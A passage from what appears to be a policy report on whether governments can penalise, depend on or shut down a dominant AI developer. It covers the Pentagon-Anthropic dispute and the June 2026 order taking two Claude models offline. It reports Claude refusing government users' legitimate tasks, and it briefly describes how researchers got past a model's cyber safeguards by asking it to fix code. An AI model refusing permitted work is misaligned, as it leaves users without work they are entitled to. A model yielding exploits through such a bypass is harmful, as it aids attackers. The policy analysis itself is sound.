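A government can also acquire a financial stake in a company before any crisis. According to Naked Capitalism's *Will the Trump Admin Buy Into OpenAI & Save Softbank?* (2026), a critical commentary, Altman offered the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. The government would then lose money whenever it punished the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a penalty that cut its share price by a tenth would cost the Treasury $5 billion. Coffee's proposal to collect fines in shares would create the same conflict of interest unless the government sold the shares or gave them to victims.

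### Keeping the service when the company fails

A company can go bankrupt without its service stopping. United Airlines kept flying through more than three years of bankruptcy, and PG&E kept supplying power. The owners lose their money and the lenders lose some of theirs, but a court can let the business keep operating or be sold. Halvard's model is a set of numbers that would stay the same under a new owner, and the company's engineers and data centres could in principle go with it.

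An AI company might be harder to transfer to new owners than an airline. An American bankruptcy court can sell its assets free of the old debts, but *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warned that it may be unclear what the company owns. A developer often relies on data and software licensed from others, and the owners of some licences may be able to block their transfer to a buyer. In the federal circuits that cover Delaware and California, where many AI companies would probably file, the bankrupt company may not be able to keep such a licence without the owner's consent. *The New Distressed Asset*, by another law firm, Spencer Fane, called training data and trained models "legally radioactive". There are almost no past cases to guide a judge.

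In a bankruptcy, a customer with a licence to a model's parameters could probably go on using them, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, but a contract that only gives access to a service is less protected. Most customers of the leading proprietary models have the second kind of contract. Someone would also have to pay the high daily cost of electricity and computing to keep the model running while the court looked for a buyer, and engineers could leave at any time.

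Governments could require developers to prepare for these problems. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress made large banks write "living wills", plans for failing in an orderly way without a bailout. Regulators can reject a plan and restrict the bank until it writes a better one. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Later that year they limited Wells Fargo's expansion because its revised plan was still inadequate.

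A living will for Halvard might list the people and licences needed to run its model and provide for a securely stored copy of the parameters, enough money for several months of computing, and a right to continued service for important customers. Britain has a useful precedent in energy. When the supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed administrators with a legal duty to keep supplying its 1.5 million customers, and they later sold the business to a competitor. Britain also has a regime for overseeing technology suppliers that its financial system cannot do without, and in July the Bank of England stressed the importance of putting it into practice.

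Such a plan would address the simplest argument for leniency, that a heavy penalty would leave hospitals and tax offices without software. It would also have been useful in the HSBC case, since the British regulator advised every agency to have contingency plans ready before any guilty plea by the bank. A prosecutor in a case against Halvard could ask for the plan and judge whether a penalty would really cause the disruption.

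A plan to transfer the service to another company would do less to ease fears of a market crash, because shareholders and lenders would still lose money even if the transfer went smoothly. Officials may also be too afraid to carry out the plan. Switzerland had a plan for closing down Credit Suisse, but when the bank failed in 2023, the authorities instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. The likely buyers of a dominant AI developer would be a few technology giants, and a sale to one of them could leave the public with an even more powerful company to oversee.

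Orderly-failure plans would therefore remove much of the excuse for leniency if regulators had the skill to test them and the power to reject them. But the plans are designed to keep a model running under a new owner, so they would not help if officials needed to stop the model itself, as they did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

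## Can a government discipline a company its military depends on?

A government that regulates an AI developer may also be its customer, and the armed forces are the customer least able to tolerate an interruption. Officials who want to punish the developer then have to deal with commanders who need its products, and that need can protect even a small, solvent company.

### How dependence builds up

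U.S. officials have to vet a company before it can support classified work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California on the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Its Claude models also needed security certification for government networks, and in June 2025 they received the highest levels for unclassified work. A rival has to pass similar checks before the military can use its model, even if that model is as good as Claude or better.

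Programmers then build software around the approved model. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to a March 2026 report in Air Force Times. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to remove Claude. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so somebody has to retest each workflow after a switch.

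Users also get attached to a system as they learn its strengths and faults. One IT contractor told the newspaper that career staff hated the order to remove Claude because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". After the order, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel.

### Why a threat to leave may be weak

Suppose a government wants to inspect the models that Halvard keeps for its own use. It threatens to stop buying from Halvard if the company refuses. Let *T* be the number of months the military needs to bring in a replacement, and *P* the number of months for which Halvard keeps serving it in the meantime. Let *L* be the monthly loss from having no adequate system, and *C* the one-off cost of rebuilding software and retraining people. If *T* is longer than *P*, leaving costs

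*C* + *L* × (*T* − *P*).

Suppose *C* is $500 million, *L* is $200 million a month, and replacing Halvard takes 15 months, with Halvard staying for the first six. Leaving would cost the government $2.3 billion, and Halvard has little reason to believe the threat unless the inspections are worth that much to the government. The size of the contract hardly matters, so this could be true even if Halvard charged only $100 million a year.

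A technical lead makes *T* longer. If rivals need two years to produce an adequate model, and certification adds no further time, leaving Halvard costs $4.1 billion. The government also needs Halvard's help to leave, even though it is punishing the company. If Halvard stopped its service at once, *P* would be zero, and even a replacement that took 15 months would cost $3.5 billion.

An AI model is easier to keep than most services. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. A military with its own copy of a model can therefore, at least technically, keep using it while looking for another supplier. Halvard's strongest threat would be to withhold its next model, which might matter a great deal if an enemy's models were improving every few months.

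### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that an AI system carries out without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the military used its models.

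In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

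On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. This is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies fill orders for national defense.

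The threats of exclusion and compulsion make more sense as bargaining tactics than as judgments about Anthropic, since it is hard to see how one company could be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Exclusion would cost Anthropic money, and compulsion would take away its control over how the military used its models. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other vendors, which was true but left out how long switching would take.

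Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours. It said it had kept its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons while accepting all lawful uses. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The Pentagon could therefore find a willing supplier in a day, but installing that supplier's models throughout its systems was much slower.

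Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. By his estimate, a replacement might not be certified until six to twelve months after the phase-out ended, though a supplier that already had clearance might need less time. Sources said that the military was still using Claude in its conflict with Iran after the ban. Some staff were replacing it as slowly as they could, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

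The government also kept negotiating. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on the latest contract language. In April the National Security Agency was reported to be deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. In June, however, the government used export controls to force two of the company's models offline.

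### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

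Lin gave weight to the government's conduct as well as its statements. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. No technical evidence in the record supported its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference it could identify was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's statements to the press.

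In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of three judges found that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had blocked government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

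Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin had found some of the same events less worrying. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

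Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The word "person" certainly covers an American company that openly insists on a contract term, while "adversary" is an odd description of one.

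The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's judgement in wartime. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The court might have been harder on the government if the company had supplied something less important.

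The Pentagon's supporters have a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, said in a statement that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon call the company to ask for an exception to one of the limits. An officer might reasonably not want to make that call during a battle.

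This argument is a reason to buy from another developer, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It is a weaker reason to impose a penalty designed for saboteurs. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If that were enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could exclude any developer whenever negotiations went badly. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

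On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans on its use by civilian agencies and in contractors' other business.

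### What the dispute tests

The government wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. It was not trying to make Anthropic test its models more carefully, admit inspectors or withdraw a dangerous product. The dispute therefore tests a government's bargaining power against a supplier it depends on, but provides little evidence about whether officials would enforce a safety rule.

The episode is mixed evidence of the government's bargaining power. The government was willing to punish a supplier whose product its own staff considered the best available. It could do so partly because OpenAI, Google and xAI offered alternatives. But it did not get the contract term it wanted from Anthropic, and it had to keep using the company's product in a war while calling it a security risk.

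The loss the government could lawfully threaten was also rather small. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, whereas Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Most of the threatened loss came from other agencies, contractors and customers afraid to be associated with the company. Lin struck down the measures that spread the damage furthest. A developer with large commercial sales can afford to lose a military contract, so a government that can threaten only that loss may have less influence than its importance as a customer suggests.

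Officials trying to enforce safety could make the same kinds of threats, but might be less willing to use them. Hegseth expected a tougher line with Anthropic to give the military more freedom. But an official who excluded Halvard for refusing an inspection would be asking the military to give up its best model to guard against a danger that might never appear.

### AT&T's two antitrust cases

The US government has faced similar choices with older companies. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T was by then building missiles and managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. It persuaded the Defense Department that a break-up would harm national security, and defence officials lobbied the Justice Department to drop the case, according to History of Computer Communications' *The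 U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*.

AT&T kept Western Electric in the 1956 settlement. In return, it had to license its patents to others and stay out of businesses other than communications. The Defense Department's support was only one reason for this outcome. The new head of antitrust enforcement had inherited 144 cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. In 1953 his staff had suggested dropping the demand for a break-up, and they needed a concession from AT&T to save face.

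The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Defense Department objected again. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's network to control its nuclear forces. This time the head of antitrust enforcement, William Baxter, refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and it completed the break-up two years later.

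The objection had some substance. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling 1983), an Army colonel's study for the National Defense University, warned that no single company would have the resources to guarantee a connection from one user to another. The military would have to deal with many suppliers, coordinate repairs among them and replace expertise that AT&T had provided. Bolling expected this to be expensive, but he also thought competition would create opportunities for the military.

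But telephones kept working through the break-up. The wires, exchanges and engineers stayed in place under new owners, and everyone had two years to prepare. The final court order also required the separated local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Baxter could therefore take the Defense Department's needs into account while rejecting its demand.

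### Boeing and SpaceX

Boeing supplies the US military with fighters and refuelling aircraft. In January 2021 prosecutors charged it with conspiring to deceive aviation regulators about the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. They agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and in May prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December, largely because of the terms for choosing an outside monitor.

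In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case against Boeing. The company promised about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending, and hired a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. The judge dismissed the charge in November, although he thought the agreement failed to hold Boeing properly to account.

The change of administration between Boeing's two deals may explain the final one better than military dependence does. Dependence is a plausible explanation, because a felony conviction can lead agencies to bar a company from new contracts, and two months before the final deal the president had announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter. But prosecutors said they made the deal because the outcome of a trial was uncertain. Boeing had also been ready to plead guilty in 2024, when the military needed it just as much, and the Pentagon could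 have waived any ban.

An earlier Boeing case shows that having a second supplier makes it easier to punish the first. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of documents from Lockheed Martin, Boeing's rival in launching military satellites. The Air Force moved seven launches to Lockheed and suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts for 20 months. It made exceptions for some launches it needed from Boeing, but it could carry out most of the punishment because Lockheed had a rocket ready.

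In June 2025 President Trump threatened to end Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews regularly to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services. Nobody had accused SpaceX of breaking a safety rule, so this case also concerns bargaining power, though it is unusual because the supplier threatened to withdraw too.

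| Case | What officials wanted or threatened | Could the military get the service another way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949–1956 | To split off its manufacturing arm | Not easily | AT&T stayed whole but accepted limits |
| AT&T, 1974–1982 | To break up the telephone system | Yes, from the same network under new owners | Break-up went ahead |
| Boeing launch units, 2003 | To suspend them for misusing a rival's documents | Mostly, from Lockheed | Suspended for 20 months, with exceptions |
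| Boeing, 2021–2025 | To convict it over the 737 MAX | Only in part, but a waiver could have kept supplies coming | Charge dismissed |
| SpaceX, 2025 | To cancel contracts | Not for most contracts | Most contracts survived |
| Anthropic, 2026 | To exclude it unless it dropped two limits | Yes, but only after a slow transition | Excluded, with a six-month phase-out |

The military's dependence protected SpaceX best, because the proposed penalty would itself have cut off a service nobody else could provide. It protected AT&T much less in 1982, because the military could keep using the same network, and it protected Boeing's launch units less because a competitor could step in. These cases are too few to prove a rule, and each outcome had other causes too.

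Who decides also matters. The Defense Department asked for much the same in both AT&T cases, and the enforcer who wanted to settle was more receptive than Baxter. Even Baxter worked for a president who could have overruled him. A state prosecutor or a court is further removed from the military's needs. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 even though OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon.

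By this reasoning, a government could discipline Halvard most easily with penalties that left its model running, such as a fine, a change of managers or compulsory inspections. It would find it much harder to impose a penalty that took the model away from the military, even if the model was the source of the danger.

### Second suppliers

The obvious remedy is to keep another supplier ready. In the Halvard example, suppose a second company has already passed certification and could take over within the six-month phase-out. The cost of leaving Halvard then falls from $2.3 billion to the $500 million needed for software and training. If the chance that the military will have to leave in a given year is 10%, having the second supplier ready saves an average of $180 million a year. The military could therefore justify paying up to that amount each year to keep the supplier ready, and perhaps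 more, because Halvard will be easier to deal with once it knows the military can leave.

Maintaining a real second supplier is expensive. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided 54 satellite launches among three companies. It expected to pay SpaceX about $5.9 billion for 28 launches and United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed, about $5.4 billion for 19. United Launch Alliance's launches therefore cost roughly a third more each, though the missions differ. The United States also spent about $3 billion on a second engine for the F-35 fighter before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011. The Pentagon estimated that finishing the engine would have cost nearly $3 billion more.

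An AI supplier might be cheaper to keep in reserve than an engine factory, since it is already developing its models for other customers. But the military would still have to pay twice for security vetting, testing and training. It would also have to give the second supplier real work, because an unused system might fail in an emergency and new users would need time to learn it.

Having a second supplier would not fully protect the military if Halvard had a technical lead. If Halvard's model could detect attacks that other models missed, the military would lose that ability when it switched. A weaker model could still handle translation, logistics and most routine analysis, so the military might use Halvard only for the few tasks that need it. Breaking with Halvard would then still hurt the military, but it would be a realistic option.

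Competition between suppliers also gives the government more bargaining power, whether it wants more safety or less. An official who cared about safety could use a second supplier to press a careless company to accept inspections. In February 2026 the Pentagon used its alternatives to seek fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's quick acceptance made it easier to punish Anthropic for refusing. A developer that insists on strict terms may lose the work to one that doesn't, so having more suppliers would make it harder for a careful company to hold out against a careless government.

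### Portable software

Agencies can also make it easier to change models. They can put a layer of software between the model and the applications that use it, so that a new model needs one new connection instead of hundreds. They can keep their own prompts, data and records of good answers, and use them to test any supplier's model. Agencies should own all of these, so that they don't have to ask the old supplier for them when a contract ends.

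The Pentagon already does some of the testing it would need to change suppliers. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. If the Pentagon ran a rival's model through the same tests each time, it would have a recent comparison and could change suppliers faster.

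Portability also has drawbacks. A common layer tends to support only the features that every model has, so users may lose whatever makes the best model better. Two models can also respond differently to the same request, especially when they work as agents over many steps. Software that connects easily to both may therefore be safe with only one, so someone still has to test each combination before soldiers rely on it.

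### What the June memorandum requires

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, or until early October, to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers.

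The memorandum does not ban single-supplier contracts or require every important system to have a tested substitute. An agency could approve five companies' models and still build its main targeting software around one of them. But the memorandum did give officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI models. If agencies accepted each other's results, a second supplier might not have to repeat every test, which could shorten the long delays in certification.

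Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But they can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, including for "operational imperatives". Such an exception is sensible when the alternative is to leave troops without a working system, but it also means the suppliers the military needs most are the most likely to escape the rule. The agency must report each exception to the White House within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require it to explain how it will avoid needing another.

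The memorandum is strictest about a supplier's power to interrupt its service. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect a military from Halvard's threats. But if Halvard discovered a dangerous fault in a model on a military network, it could only warn the Pentagon, and the officials with the most reason to keep the model running would decide whether to switch it off.

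## Can a government order a leading developer to switch off a model?

A shutdown order is a binding government order to withdraw a model, suspend access to it or stop its development. Nobody knew whether a leading AI company would obey one until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon and the company had taken its two newest models offline worldwide by that night.

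### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both have the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS News. The administration says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. The department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement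 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern.

The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

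*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

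Anthropic also trained a new filter. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Beyond this fix, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power.

### The probable legal basis

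The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover information as well as goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

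The law applies more clearly to a model's parameters than to customers' use of the model. Someone who uses Fable online receives answers, while the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Officials could argue that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology, but that would justify blocking only those answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Rozenshtein also pointed out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

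Anthropic would have had trouble raising these objections in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't challenge the decision merely as unreasonable.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic described the bypass as asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults. The researchers had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit the flaw.

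Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But a reporter told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted, and officials released few details to support their own view.

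Anthropic seems to have the stronger factual case. Still, the officials' worry was reasonable, since a small hole in a model's safeguards may lead to a larger one. They acted the same day Jassy raised the alarm, and they had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic acknowledged that none existed and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Amazon was an unusual informant because it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and also develops competing models. Its warning is more credible because it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, but the rivalry makes it less credible, and outsiders can't tell how much either mattered. A dominant developer's investors and suppliers would probably have more to lose by reporting it than Amazon did.

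### The customers

People who defend computer systems complained most. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers had equally good tools, and that the ban left them less time to do so.

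Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded by saying "it is never a good idea to have one option". The research firm Gartner told businesses to treat both government intervention and the supplier's own failures as risks of buying AI.

### What the order proves

The June order shows that a government can stop a leading AI developer. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours. According to Bove, Politico had reported that the company turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the order. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long fight.

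But this shutdown disrupted customers about as little as a shutdown can. Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly any customer can have rebuilt important software around it. People could go back to the model they had used the week before or switch to a competitor. Willison (2026) judged in July, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, that competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had forced Anthropic to drop a plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions.

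Older models would make a shutdown less disruptive, even if the developer were dominant. If officials suspended Halvard's newest model in its first week, hospitals could go back to the previous one. Hospitals would have much more trouble if they had used the suspended model for a year and Halvard had retired its predecessor, or if every version had the same fault.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that an order prevents a disaster, *D* the damage the disaster would do, *c* the daily cost of the shutdown and *t* its length in days. Counting only these, the order is worth issuing if

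*q* × *D* > *c* × *t*.

Suppose a government orders an 18-day shutdown to prevent a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. If customers have good substitutes and lose $20 million a day, the shutdown costs $360 million and is worth ordering if it has more than a 0.18% chance of preventing the disaster. If hospitals, banks and tax offices have no substitute and lose $2 billion a day, the shutdown costs $36 billion and the chance must be above 18%, and few officials would be that confident on the day of a first warning.

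Substitutes also make an order less useful. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker shut out of Fable could have done the same work with GPT-5.5, so the order prevented almost nothing. If Halvard's model were the only one with a dangerous ability, suspending it could remove the danger. Dominance therefore increases both the disruption an order causes and its possible benefit. I expect the disruption to weigh more with officials, because hospitals would report it the same morning, while officials couldn't show that the order had prevented an attack.

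Some of the harm would be hard to express in money. A hospital that no longer employs the people who did a job by hand cannot rehire them within days. Banks normally fail one at a time, but they could all lose their fraud checks at once. The government might also lose tools it needed for the emergency that prompted the order.

### OpenAI in 2026 and Italy in 2023

While Fable was still offline, the government persuaded a second company to hold back a model without ordering it to. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and released the model broadly on 9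 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term norm (Fortune, 2026). The company had just seen the government shut down a rival's models, so its choice was not entirely free. Such a request causes little disruption because customers haven't started using the model. It also involves no formal finding and gives a court little to review. An official who wanted to avoid legal safeguards would have good reason to ask first and issue orders only when a company refused.

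In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority formally ordered a temporary ban on ChatGPT and, unlike the Commerce Department, gave its reasons publicly from the start. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the authority published a list of the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. The order changed OpenAI's conduct, but many Italians who wanted ChatGPT apparently found a way to keep using it.

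All three interventions came early. Fable was three days old, GPT-5.6 was unreleased, and ChatGPT had been public for four months. None shows what would happen if a government tried to withdraw a model that a whole economy had relied on for years.

### The powers and their triggers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model out of use. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after one of its evaluations has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can first negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

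A developer that ignores the Commission faces a fine, which the Act would cap at $1.2 billion for Halvard. If Halvard earned more than that in Europe, it might pay the fine and keep selling the model, at least until the Commission imposed further penalties.

The United States has no comparable statute, but several members of Congress have proposed one. The most detailed proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are much like those in SB 53, and it counts only certain kinds of incident. One is a model's help with a cyber weapon, but only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order against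 Fable would probably not have met this condition.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to allow it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

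The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Its sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models but have not yet released the bill's text. A third, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that California's government recommended a state shutdown power in November.

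| Power | Status in December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as the Commerce Department used them in June | In force | National security, with no published standard for AI models |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill in committee | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines |
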